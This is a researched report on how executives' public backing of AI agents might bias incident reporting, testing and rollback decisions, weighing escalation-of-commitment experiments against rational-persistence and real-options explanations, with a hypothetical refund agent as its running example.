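# Executive Commitment to AI Agents and Its Effect on Internal Safety Assessment

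## AI agents at work and how companies judge their safety

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other computer systems, such as changing code or customer records, with limited human approval. During 2025 and 2026 many large companies deployed agents, often with a senior leader promising results in public. The staff who report an agent's faults, test it and decide whether to withdraw it then answer, directly or through one or two managers, to someone with a stake in its success. Since the 1970s, management researchers have studied a related problem called escalation of commitment, in which people continue or increase their investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Whether it affects safety work on AI agents is a newer question, and much of the evidence comes from press reports that the companies partly dispute.

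### An agent that issues refunds

For example, a hypothetical online retailer might connect a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to its customer-service software. When a customer writes that a parcel never came, the software passes the message to the model, which looks up the order and the courier's tracking record, compares both with the retailer's refund policy and chooses an action. A plain chatbot could only reply, but this refund agent can also refund up to £200 an order without anyone's approval and change the delivery address, email address or saved card on the customer's account.

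Those permissions are the reason for buying the refund agent, but they also make its mistakes more serious. A chatbot's wrong answer misinforms one customer, who may well notice, while the refund agent can wrongly move money or give a stranger access to an account, and repeat the mistake thousands of times before anyone checks.

Estimates of how many companies use AI agents depend a good deal on who answers the survey. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (2026) drew on 3,500 telephone interviews with British businesses of at least five employees, weighted by size and sector. It found that 16% used AI of any kind and that 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. The sample was representative, but the interviews date from February to May 2025. The government's second survey, the Department for Business, Innovation,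 Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), ran from January to April 2026. It found that general AI use had doubled to 32%, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026).

Most businesses are small, but the disputes over executive backing concern very large ones. The most recent figure for large firms comes from McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. Its *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 40% of organisations with revenues of $1 billion or more were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share was 22%. Vendors report even higher figures. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents to a survey by Genpact, a business-services company, reported agents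 in production, though only 20% said their companies used them broadly and consistently.

Estimates of AI adoption vary partly because surveys measure it differently. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, while a survey of senior executives had put the figure for UK firms at 71%. The ONS attributes such gaps partly to the difference between bottom-up measures of use and leaders' top-down views. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) attributes them mainly to sampling and units of analysis, but adds that social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, may contribute. An executive's account of how widely a company uses agents is therefore weak evidence on its own.

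### The path of a safety signal

Suppose a support worker at the retailer opens a complaint from a customer who can no longer log in. The worker sees in the record that the refund agent changed the email address on the account the day before. The person who asked for the change knew the order number and postcode but did not own the account. The same person then requested a refund to a new card, and the agent paid it.

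The worker can mention this to a manager or fix the one account and move on. Psychologists call people's reluctance to pass bad news to those above them the mum effect, and it can keep the problem from ever being recorded. If the worker does speak up, an engineer opens an incident report, an internal record that a system caused or nearly caused harm, usually with a severity level and a stated cause. Many technology companies grade severity from 1 (an emergency) to 4 or 5 (the least severe). The grade determines who gets called at night and which executives see the report.

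The severity and cause fields both leave room for judgement. On the first day nobody knows whether the agent has given away one account or four hundred, so the severity is a guess. The cause is harder to judge, because the engineer could write that the agent accepted weak proof of identity, that someone had configured the identity check badly, or that the company had given the agent permissions it never needed. All of these may be true of the same event, but only the first counts against the agent in the statistics that executives later read. The public argument over incidents at Amazon is about much the same choice.

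The team that runs the agent then writes a review, which engineers often call a post-mortem, that reconstructs what happened and lists repairs. Next, testers carry out an evaluation, which tests whether the agent is safe and reliable enough to deploy or keep. They might write five hundred requests from impostors, some clumsy and some well informed, run them against a copy of the agent and count how often it gives an impostor access to an account. People have to choose the requests, the number of runs and the pass mark, and decide whether three failures in five hundred is a pass.

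Finally, a manager decides whether to keep the agent as it is, restrict it or withdraw it. Rollback means withdrawing an agent, or cutting its permissions, and returning to the earlier way of working. For the retailer, a mild rollback would send every change of email address back to a human, and a full one would put people back on every conversation. A manager may also understand the report and do nothing. Researchers call decision-makers' failure to act on bad news they have received the deaf effect. One defence is a stopping rule, a condition set in advance under which managers pause or end a project. For instance, the retailer could suspend account editing if the agent gives away more than one account in any week.

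Companies arrange these jobs differently, and small ones give several to the same person. A common arrangement in a large company looks like this.

| Step | Who usually does it | Whom they usually report to |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | Support staff or engineers on call | Head of customer service or of engineering |
| Filing the incident report | Engineer on call or an incident manager | Head of engineering |
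| Writing the review | The team that runs the agent | Product or technology executive |
| Testing the agent again | Test engineers, sometimes with security or risk staff | Product or technology executive; for the others, the chief security or risk officer |
| Keeping, restricting or withdrawing it | Product manager for small changes, a senior executive for large ones | Senior executive; for large changes, the chief executive |

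The product or technology executive in several of these rows is often the sponsor, the executive who championed the deployment and whom colleagues identify with its success. In those cases, pay and promotions for the people who write the review, and for most of those who run the tests, are decided in the sponsor's part of the company. Risk officers and internal auditors work outside it, and the auditors usually report to a committee of the board.

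A separate reporting line does not guarantee influence, though it seems to help. Between April and June 2026, IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI strategy, governance, implementation or results. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reported that few of them controlled the investment decisions that determine where agents are deployed. Yet 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. That figure may be high, because IBM sells AI products and has an interest in describing controls as a bottleneck. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that enthusiastic leaders simply ignore the staff who oversee AI risk.

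Companies still rely heavily on people to check their agents. Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents for *Measuring Agents in Production*. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a human had to step in, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Models have improved a great deal since then, and agents can probably now run for longer without human intervention. But when Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies for *Agentic AI in Industry*, they found that agents could do more in experiments than the companies could verify well enough to put into production. When verification is that hard, a test result rarely settles whether an agent is ready for production, and the decision depends more on the opinion of whoever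 reads the result.

Companies also seem unsure how much of their safety assessment to automate. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports a trade-press survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% of respondents allowed some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Corporate policy seldom changes that much in a month, so some of the drop may reflect differences in who answered.

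### What leaders commit

Executive commitment is a leader's visible backing of a project, through public statements, usage targets, budgets or staffing plans. Some of these are easier for a company to take back than others, which affects what happens when the refund agent fails its tests.

Usage targets are the easiest commitments to drop. A leader who tells every department to route half its conversations through the agent can cancel that target with a second message, although a target included in performance reviews lasts longer. Softer versions are also spreading in government. In a survey of 30 UK departments, 30% had issued a general instruction to staff to use AI, up from 10% a year earlier, according to Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI*.

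Budgets are harder to reverse. The company can't recover money already spent on connecting the agent to the retailer's systems, and a contract with a supplier may run for years, but next year's spending can still be changed. Reversing a public promise costs no money, but it can be embarrassing. If the chief executive has told investors that the agent will handle 80% of conversations by Christmas, withdrawing the agent in October means explaining why, and most of the embarrassment falls on the chief executive.

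Job cuts made in expectation of the agent are the hardest to undo. If the retailer has already dismissed 300 of its 400 support staff, it can't return to its earlier way of working overnight, because hiring and training replacements takes months. Until then, a rollback would mean long queues and unanswered customers, so a manager who keeps a faulty agent running may be choosing the lesser harm.

Cuts on that scale remain unusual. The US Census Bureau's *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found AI-related decreases in employment at only 2% of firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise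 productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Both studies cover AI in general, not just agents, but they show leaders forming staffing expectations before they have seen productivity gains.

### What the evidence has to settle

Executive backing could distort safety work at three points on the path, and each calls for its own evidence.

Staff may file fewer incident reports about an agent that leaders have backed, or give the same fault a lower severity or a more convenient cause. Few reports are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, since staff may be afraid to report problems. Evaluations of a backed agent may also become shorter, easier or later, or someone may move the pass mark after seeing the score. When there is evidence of harm, companies may be slower to roll back a backed agent, letting it keep its permissions for longer than another system would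 on the same evidence.

Each of these is a comparison with what would have happened without executive backing, and hardly any company publishes enough information to make one. The available material combines measurements by researchers, mostly in other settings; reports by journalists, based on documents and unnamed employees; and inferences that connect the two.

A clear finding that companies keep faulty agents would not explain why they do. One explanation is that leaders who chose an agent judge bad news about it too leniently because of self-justification, which means defending an earlier decision to protect one's self-image or standing with others. The classic evidence is a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, in which business students put more money into a failing division when they had picked it themselves.

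Another explanation is that persistence is reasonable. New systems often fail early and then improve, the human staff they replace also make mistakes, and repairing a system may cost far less than withdrawing it. On this view, an executive who keeps the refund agent after one stolen account and tightens its identity check has weighed the evidence correctly.

The last is market or career pressure. Leaders press ahead because investors and competitors punish delay, and employees keep quiet to keep their jobs. This can happen even if nobody is wrong about the agent. The sponsor may know exactly how often the agent gives accounts away and still expect to lose more by stopping.

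The explanations can be true of the same company at once, and outsiders will struggle to tell them apart when nobody knows what an agent is worth, which is often the case. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* says that 76% of respondents at large institutions in a survey of the financial industry found the value of AI hard to measure. If a sponsor can't show that the refund agent pays for itself, it is also hard for anyone else to show that the sponsor is wrong about it.

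## The case that commitment biases judgement

Suppose the retailer's sponsor learns that the refund agent has handed a customer's account to a thief. Buying the agent may have been a mistake, or the agent may only need a tighter identity check and a few more months of funding. Anyone who received the report would have to decide which. On the escalation view, the sponsor is badly placed to decide fairly, because calling the purchase a mistake means admitting their own error.

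Self-justification theory concerns how people defend their own past decisions. It is narrower than the common complaint that leaders are too optimistic, since optimists expect too much of any project, including those other people started. Self-justification matters most when a decision turns out badly, because a leader whose project is going well has nothing to defend. Further spending on a failing project keeps open the chance of a recovery that would prove the original choice right. In its strongest form, the theory therefore implies that bad news can make the responsible person more committed.

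If bad news strengthened sponsors' commitment to AI agents, incident reports would be less likely to lead to rollbacks, because that process depends on evidence of harm making managers more cautious. A thorough report might lead the sponsor to give the refund agent a larger budget, and better testers would strengthen the sponsor's commitment by finding more problems. In a weaker version of the claim, sponsors become less generous to the agent after bad news but remain more generous than a newcomer would be. The original experiment supported the strong version, while later ones mostly support the weak version or neither.

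### Staw's experiment

Barry Staw published the original experiment in 1976 as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. In it, 240 undergraduate business students at the University of Illinois each played a financial executive at a fictional company with falling earnings. The company had $10 million of extra development money for one of its two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Some students chose the division themselves and wrote a short justification, while others read that another financial officer had already chosen.

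All the students then saw financial results for the following five years. In the good version, the division that got the money had returned to profit while the other kept declining. In the bad version, the funded division's losses had grown and the other had recovered. Finally, the students divided another $20 million between the divisions as they liked, and Staw recorded how much they gave to the division that had received the first $10 million.

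Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that division $13.07 million on average. The other three groups gave much less: $9.18 million after a choice of their own that turned out well, $9.43 million after someone else's bad choice and $8.35 million after someone else's good one.

The theory rests on comparing all four figures. After bad results, having made the choice oneself added $3.64 million (13.07 minus 9.43). After good results, it added only $0.83 million (9.18 minus 8.35). Statisticians call the $2.81 million difference between those amounts an interaction, because the effect of having made the choice depended on the results.

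The interaction distinguishes escalation from more ordinary motives, which don't produce it. People may just like the divisions they pick, but then making the choice should increase funding about as much after good results as after bad. They may also think that a struggling division needs money more than a healthy one does. Some of Staw's students apparently did, since those who inherited the first decision also gave slightly more after bad results, but people can reason that way whether or not they made the decision. Self-justification requires both a decision of one's own and a bad outcome, so it should produce a jump in funding only in the group with both.

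The interaction between responsibility and results was also the weakest of Staw's statistical results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) expresses each effect as a partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in allocations that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. The value was 0.057 for responsibility, 0.071 for good or bad results, and 0.023 for the interaction, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.064. The effect that distinguishes self-justification from simpler motives could therefore have been very small.

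### What the replications found

Dhanda and colleagues also repeated the experiment, after preregistering their hypotheses and methods. They used Staw's case and financial figures, recruited Americans online in November 2018 and analysed 400 responses. The participants' average age was 39. The table compares their results with Staw's, in millions of dollars out of the $20 million.

| Average given to the division that got the first money | Original, 1976 | Replication, 2025 |
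|---|---|---|
| Own choice, bad results | 13.07 | 8.41 |
| Own choice, good results | 9.18 | 11.49 |
| Someone else's choice, bad results | 9.43 | 6.99 |
| Someone else's choice, good results | 8.35 | 9.02 |
| Extra for own choice after bad results | 3.64 | 1.42 |
| Extra for own choice after good results | 0.83 | 2.47 |

People again gave more to a division they had chosen themselves. Averaged over good and bad results, the difference was nearly $2 million, or 0.41 standard deviations, which is close to the original. But unlike in the original, participants gave less to a division that had failed, whoever had chosen it. Those who had picked the failing division themselves gave the larger share of the new money, $11.59 million, to its rival. There was no sign of the interaction between responsibility and results (p = 0.27), and the estimated effect of having chosen a division was larger after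 good results than after bad ones.

The replication supports the weak version of the escalation view and contradicts the strong one. Dhanda and colleagues count the effect of responsibility as support for self-justification. That seems generous, because having made the decision added most when the decision had turned out well, and nobody needs to justify a good result. A lasting liking for one's own choice, or confidence in the reasons behind it, fits these figures better. The gap most relevant to a failing agent is the $1.42 million after bad results, and it is not among the pairwise differences for which the replication reports support.

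Another experiment in the same paper found no effect of responsibility. It adapted a scenario from a 2007 study by Wong and Kwong, in which someone bets $10 that a bus will arrive soon. Some of the 568 participants imagined they had made the bet, and others imagined they had taken it over from a friend, but both groups were about equally willing to continue. The effect size for responsibility (partial eta squared) was 0.14 in the original study and 0.001 in the new one.

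Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, had already tried Staw's task on 365 Polish speakers and found even less of an effect. Participants gave about the same amount to the earlier choice whether or not they had made it themselves (p = 0.83), and there was no interaction. The sample gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations, so an effect as large as the American one would probably have shown up.

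Białek and colleagues left out the step in which students wrote a justification for their first choice, arguing that Staw's hypothesis didn't depend on it and that writing would improve participants' memory of the case. This change may have mattered, because a person who has written down their reasons has more to defend later. An executive who explains to investors why the company is buying an agent does much the same thing in front of a larger audience, so the Polish version may have removed part of what makes executive commitment strong.

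Participants in the study by Białek and colleagues gave more money to successful projects, whereas Staw's students gave more after bad results. Białek and colleagues also wrongly describe this finding as consistent with Staw's. Staw's original study found that bad news strengthens commitment, but neither the Polish nor the American replication did.

Doubts about the result long predate both replications. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) tested only Staw's condition in which participants made the first choice themselves and it turned out badly, and they observed no escalation. Some kinds of participant cut the failing division's funding, while others split the money about equally. Białek and colleagues list further attempts with mixed results. Escalation appeared in simulated managerial decisions but not in a marketing study, and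 among German participants but not Chinese ones. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the Polish study as failed. It records a 2022 study, which tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, as mixed.

It is unclear why business students in the 1970s behaved so differently. Dhanda and colleagues suggest that differences between the participant groups might explain some of the discrepancy, but note that an effect confined to one population is weaker evidence about people in general. This matters for executives because they resemble neither 1970s undergraduates nor people who answer online surveys for small payments.

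### Responsibility or preference

Responsibility may not explain even the weak version. In Staw's design, students who made the first choice always got the division they preferred, while those who inherited it often got a division they would have turned down. The responsible group therefore contained more people who believed in their division. They may have kept funding it because they still thought it was the better investment, not to defend themselves. The psychologist Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues made this argument in 2009, and in their two studies the effect of responsibility disappeared once they accounted for participants' initial preferences.

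The same problem arises with any sponsor, who presumably championed the refund agent because it looked promising. A sponsor who persists out of belief should be open to good evidence that the belief is wrong, but one who is protecting a reputation might keep demanding more evidence however much the testers produce.

Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, used a card game played for real money to separate responsibility from preference. In one of their three experiments, 49 people each played 150 hands of simplified poker against a computer. Players could see both hands and three of the five shared cards, so they could estimate their chances. They started each hand with 150 points and could spend 50 to reveal a fourth card. They could then quit with the remaining 100 points or stake them to see the last card. A win returned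 300 points, and a loss returned nothing.

Rare ties aside, a player with probability p of losing earns an average of 300 × (1 − p) points by continuing and 100 by quitting. Continuing is therefore better whenever p is below two-thirds. For example, continuing earns an average of 150 points when the chance of losing is 50%, but only 60 when it is 80%. Staw's task has no such correct answer because nobody can know what its fictional division would earn.

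In some hands the player made the first 50-point investment. In others, one of two computer advisers made it, and players knew which adviser it was. One adviser invested at random, and the other only when the odds were favourable. Before the game, players had looked through all 150 hands and said whether they would invest in each, which gave the researchers a measure of preference for every hand, including those the advisers would start.

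Players were more likely to continue with hands they had said they would back, as Schulz-Hardt's argument implies. But when the odds and their stated preference were the same, they were also more likely to continue with hands they had started themselves than with hands from either adviser, even the one they knew was choosing well. A preregistered online experiment with 80 people found the same pattern. Responsibility made players stay too long with bad hands, but it also kept them from giving up too early on good ones.

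This is better evidence than Staw's that responsibility has an effect of its own, but a yes-or-no answer before the game is a coarse measure of preference. Players reached the second decision in a hand of their own only if they had chosen to invest in it when points were at stake, whereas an adviser could start a hand that the player liked only mildly. The players' own hands may therefore have included more that they strongly liked, so preference could still explain some of the apparent effect of responsibility.

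Negrini, Riedl and Wibral found no effect of responsibility in another paid experiment, reported in 2020. Doerflinger and colleagues think uncertainty may explain the difference. Negrini's participants didn't know the cost of the first investment or its likelihood of success when they made it, so they had little basis for judging whether they had chosen well. A sponsor who buys a new kind of AI agent is often closer to their position than to that of someone with full information, which counts against the escalation view.

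People can also escalate when they have no decision of their own to defend. According to prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. Doerflinger and colleagues tested this in their online experiment by telling half the players that they began with 27,000 points and would lose some on each hand, and the other half that they began with nothing and would gain some. The payoffs were identical, but players who saw them as losses continued more often. The difference appeared mainly in hands that an adviser had started. A manager who inherits the refund agent might therefore also persist if colleagues describe withdrawal as losing £3 million, so replacing the sponsor may not be enough to prevent escalation.

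*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies, is the main attempt to compare such causes across the older literature. According to Doerflinger and colleagues, it found that preference for the initial decision had a small positive effect on escalation, which Sleesman's team judged too weak to fully explain the effect of responsibility. This finding gives some support to the self-justification theory.

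However, the meta-analysis also compared studies in which participants made the first decision with studies that only assigned it to them, and escalation was about the same in both. If people escalate to defend their own choices, they should escalate more when they actually made the choice than when they were told to imagine making it. The finding is also a problem for the preference account, since people usually like what they have chosen better than what they have been given. Publication bias towards positive results can also skew a meta-analysis, and this one came out years before the Polish and American replications of Staw's experiment.

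### Public commitments and reputation

Staw's students divided the money without an audience, while an executive who backs an AI agent has often told employees, investors and reporters about it. A public commitment seems harder to abandon, but researchers had done little to test this. Sleesman and colleagues concluded that the field had concentrated on features of projects and on individual psychology "at the expense of social and structural factors". For companies deploying agents, those factors include promises to investors, rivalry among executives and who decides whose promotion.

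*Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments on reputation with 3,888 people recruited online. In the scenario, a company has completed 90% of the work on a product when a competitor launches a better one. The decision-maker can pay to finish the inferior product or stop and accept the loss. In earlier studies with nearly identical scenarios but no previous investment, most people refused to invest, so Dorison and colleagues treated finishing the product as escalation.

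In the experiment on publicity, participants made this decision themselves. Some knew that a stranger would see their decision and could then send them more or less money, while others knew it would stay private. Among the 1,589 people in the final analysis, publicity made no detectable difference. The odds of escalating were 1.05 times as high in public as in private (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.32), so publicity could still raise the odds by up to about a third.

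Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed others' standards so thoroughly that they behave as if someone were always watching. The audience may also have been too weak to matter, since an anonymous stranger with a small sum to send has far less power than a board that can dismiss a chief executive. More importantly, the experiment varied who would see the decision to continue, but nobody had promised anything in public beforehand, so it doesn't show how much harder it is to withdraw an agent after making a promise to investors.

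The other two experiments examined what observers think of people who persist. In one, 429 people rated a chief executive who either finished the inferior product or dropped it. They rated the one who finished it higher on integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35). The difference in perceived ability was smaller and not statistically significant. Observers seem to have taken persistence mainly as a sign of good character.

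In the other experiment, 602 observers could send money to a decision-maker, and the researchers would triple the amount sent. The observers did not know that the decision-maker was fictitious. On average, they sent 60% of their money to someone who had escalated and 47% to someone who had stopped. Their trust had some basis, because when real participants played the decision-maker, those who escalated chose to return 35% of the tripled money, compared with 31% for those who stopped.

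These results suggest that a sponsor could have a reason to persist even without a self-image to protect, because other people reward persistence. An executive who drops the refund agent after two bad months may look unreliable as well as mistaken. But the observers were strangers who met each decision-maker only once and had small sums at stake. The scenario also made persistence look fairly harmless, since finishing a poor product mostly wastes the company's own money. When an agent gives away customers' accounts, those customers have little reason to admire the executive who stands by it, and directors worried about lawsuits might not admire that executive either.

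An older experiment, Frederick Fox and Barry Staw's *The Trapped Administrator* (1979), came closer to the pressures executives face. Participants played an administrator whose policy was going badly. Fox and Staw varied how secure the administrator's job was and how strongly others in the organisation had resisted the policy. Both job insecurity and resistance increased participants' commitment to the failing policy. Dorison and colleagues call the study a notable exception to the neglect of social incentives.

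If Fox and Staw's results hold for AI agents, the sponsors most likely to persist would be those who had overruled objections to get the agent approved and whose own positions depended on its success. Opposition is likely where a company plans to replace staff with an agent, and the support workers who report its faults may also stand to lose their jobs. A sponsor could then easily dismiss accurate reports as self-interested. However, this prediction about sponsors is inferred from a role-playing exercise, and fear of losing one's job is a rational reason to defend a policy as well as a possible source of bias. The results therefore fit the career-pressure explanation at least as well as self-justification.

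### From allocation tasks to executives

These experiments apply to executives only if real responsibility works roughly as it did in the laboratory. Staw's students were responsible for their decision for less than an afternoon. A sponsor may have argued for the refund agent for a year, hired people to run it and accepted a bonus that depends on it, all of which could make the bias stronger. But executives have experience of failed projects, which could make it weaker. They also often share decisions with a board, a finance department and a supplier, and a sponsor who can blame the supplier has less to justify.

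For these findings to apply, the sponsor's decision must also resemble the experimental task. Meyer (2012) observes in *Early termination of failing projects* that experiments on escalation usually describe a simple project at a particular point in time. A company running an AI agent gets new evidence every day and can change its mind many times. The card game is closer to this because players faced the same kind of choice repeatedly. Responsibility made them more likely to continue, but they still abandoned bad hands far more readily than good ones.

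Another difference is that participants in Staw's task and its replications divided a budget, and no one outside the fictional company could be harmed. Safety decisions about an agent include grading the severity of an incident, choosing a pass mark or removing the permission to edit accounts. Funding and permissions are separate decisions, so a sponsor who would happily give a disappointing agent another £2 million might still cut off its access to customers' accounts the same day. Generous funding is therefore at best indirect evidence of leniency about harm.

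If the replication's result carries over, the bias is probably moderate. Participants allocated more to an option they had chosen themselves, but the extra was only about a tenth of the money available, and they still moved funds away from failure. A bias of that size would rarely save an agent that had given away four hundred accounts, but it could easily decide the outcome when testers find three failures in five hundred attempts and nobody agreed beforehand how many were acceptable.

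The hardest condition to meet is that the sponsor's commitment must affect other people's work. In Staw's task, the same person read the bad results and divided the money, and the results were clear figures that nobody had softened. At the retailer, the staff who report faults and run the tests may have had no part in choosing the agent, and so would have no decision of their own to justify. The sponsor's commitment could still bias their work if the sponsor gives them instructions, controls their pay or makes them afraid to report bad news, but neither Staw's experiment nor its replications included subordinates.

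## The case that persistence is reasonable or that markets drive it

A sponsor who keeps funding a disappointing AI agent may be judging it soundly. Some researchers hold that persisting after bad news is often the right decision, and that critics call it escalation mainly because they know how the project ended. Others agree that companies keep bad projects too long but blame pay, career risk and competition, which would push almost any leader to do the same. Either view could explain much of the behaviour that Staw attributed to self-justification, so a company's decision to keep a faulty agent is not, alone, evidence for one explanation over another.

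### Ambiguous results

In 1987 the management researcher Michael Bowen argued that many supposed cases of escalation are dilemmas rather than errors. Continuing is an error only if the decision-maker has information that the project is failing, and a bad result alone doesn't establish that. A loss of £1 million in the first year could mean that the refund agent doesn't work, or it could be the ordinary cost of getting it to work. The retailer could tell which only if it had set a standard beforehand, such as the largest loss it would accept. Bowen allowed that people may sometimes keep spending on a project they know is failing, but thought that existing research had not shown this.

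Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, add that earlier studies never explained how a project can be both failing and uncertain. If its prospects are uncertain, nobody yet knows that it is failing.

Disagreements about an AI agent can easily take this form. Suppose the refund agent gives away three accounts in 10,000 requests. Nobody measured how often human staff made the same mistake, and one of the thieves used a trick that engineers have since blocked. The head of security and the sponsor could both take this evidence into account and still disagree, with the head of security concluding that the agent is unsafe and the sponsor seeing an early fault that the team has mostly fixed.

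Bowen (1987), in *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, tested the idea on 208 students who made a series of investment decisions. Some received ambiguous results, and some had a standard for judging results. Students who saw their results as clearly bad stopped investing, while those who saw them as ambiguous invested more. Having a standard also seemed to reduce further investment when results fell below it.

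A later laboratory study, *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, found much the same among people who repeatedly allocated money to market a software product. Participants first received either clear or ambiguous results, and half of each group had a standard. Everyone then received bad news. Only those who had started with ambiguous results escalated, and having a standard weakened the effect.

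Both experiments support Bowen's claim that ambiguity prolongs investment, but neither shows that the extra investment was wise. Ambiguous results are also easier for a biased person to interpret favourably. In Doerflinger and colleagues' card game, players stayed longer with their own hands even though they could estimate the odds, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

People can disagree about whether a leader escalated even after a project ends. William Bennett, the premier of British Columbia, proposed EXPO 86, a world's fair in Vancouver, and argued for it in public as its projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion. It lost more than $300 million. Staw and Jerry Ross treated the fair as a model case of escalation by a leader who had staked his political career on it. But Bennett told Radzicki and colleagues that the organisers had also wanted to attract tourists, trade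 and international attention and to improve the city's infrastructure. By those standards, the operating loss did not necessarily make the fair a failure.

Bennett may have been right, but a leader with a reputation to protect would probably have said the same thing. International attention is also a goal that almost any expensive fair would meet. The sponsor of an AI agent can offer a similar defence, because even an agent that fails to save money teaches the company something. This defence is more convincing if, before the results came in, the sponsor named learning as a goal and said how much the company would pay for it.

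Radzicki and colleagues also built a computer model in which a manager escalates without making an error. The manager starts with estimates of the project's total benefits and costs, revises them as figures come in, and becomes more or less willing to invest accordingly. A manager who started with a high estimate of the benefits could reasonably spend a great deal before learning that it was wrong. But the model doesn't explain why the first estimate was high or why the manager revises it slowly, and a self-justifying sponsor could be biased in both.

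### Alternatives and options

In 1986, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale offered another explanation that doesn't depend on ego. People deciding whether to continue a project often neglect its opportunity cost, meaning what else they could do with the money. Stopping then looks like a pure loss, while continuing offers some hope. In their experiment, participants were less willing to continue when the alternatives were explicit.

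If Northcraft and Neale are right, a sponsor might persist because nobody has presented a better use for the money. The remedy would be to compare the request for more funding with another proposal, such as spending the next £500,000 on 15 support workers. The sponsor needs a fair comparison to make the case for the agent, and may have good reasons for still preferring it afterwards.

Continuing a project can make economic sense even when it will probably fail. The investment may be a real option, which gives a company the right, but not the obligation, to invest more later, when it knows more. The company pays a small amount now to keep a large gain possible. If it learns that the project is unlikely to pay off, it stops and loses only what it has paid.

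For example, suppose an American retailer's refund agent loses $50,000 a month compared with using human staff. A better model is due in three months. The company believes there is a 50% chance that the new model will make the agent work, in which case it will earn $100,000 a month for a year. If it doesn't, the company will withdraw the agent at once. Ignoring interest, the expected value of continuing is

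0.5 × 12 × $100,000 − 3 × $50,000 = $450,000.

If stopping means giving up on the new model, it is worth nothing, so the company should continue. This holds as long as the chance of success is above 12.5%, because a 12.5% chance of $1.2 million is worth $150,000, which is what the company will lose while waiting. Half the time, though, the company will have paid for three more months of a failing agent and gained nothing, and to outsiders that would look just like escalation of commitment.

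Desai and Chulkov (2009), in *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, warn that companies that ignore such options will cancel projects too early. They also use a bandit problem, in which a company tries several technologies one at a time and keeps the best. It can make sense to try a risky technology with a large possible payoff first, because a company that settles for a safe one may never find out whether the risky one worked. When a company searches in this order, early bad news is normal.

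Managers seem to think of projects as options to some extent. Iowa State University's *Getting real about biz options* describes a 2006 study of 123 firms by Amrit Tiwana, Mark Keil and Robert Fichman, which found that some managers who escalated their commitment to a troubled project were not acting irrationally. According to Desai and Chulkov, managers in the study recognised and valued the options in information-technology projects. This is evidence about why managers continue a project, but treating it as an option also requires them to stop when the option expires.

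In the example, the expected gain depends on the company withdrawing the agent if the new model disappoints. If the company kept the agent and continued to lose $50,000 a month, that gain would disappear after another 18 months. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that companies are often bad at stopping projects. The holder of a financial option sees a market price, faces an expiry date and can't affect the value of the underlying asset. A company, however, can keep changing its project and can never prove that the project can't succeed. After each failure, someone can suggest another three months, a different group of customers or a new technical approach.

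The sponsor of an AI agent can almost always point to a new model a few months away, so the calculation that justified waiting for the last model can also justify waiting for the next. To avoid waiting indefinitely, the company has to lower its estimate of the chance of success after each disappointment. If it halves the estimate each time, from 50% to 25% and then 12.5%, it should fund two attempts and would gain nothing on average from a third. It could set that limit before the first attempt.

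Adner and Levinthal also distinguish between executives who are "holding the option" and managers who are "being the option". An executive with twenty projects can drop one without much consequence, while the manager of that project may lose their job. Staff at one technology company they spoke to used "death row" to describe projects that the company had formally agreed to end but that kept surviving. Fixed milestones and deadlines help, but they also end some projects that were about to produce something useful.

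A company's record of ending agents can help show whether it treats them as options. Adner and Levinthal expect companies that follow options logic properly to abandon projects earlier and more often than others. A company that describes every agent as an experiment but has never ended one is probably not treating them as options.

### Executive support and project success

There is also a practical argument for leaders who stand by a project. Studies of information technology have long associated top management support with success. Raymond Young and Ernest Jordan concluded from case studies in 2008 that this support was the most important factor, ahead of the project methods that textbooks recommend. The title of a 2013 study by Young and Simon Poon describes it as "almost always necessary and sometimes sufficient for success."

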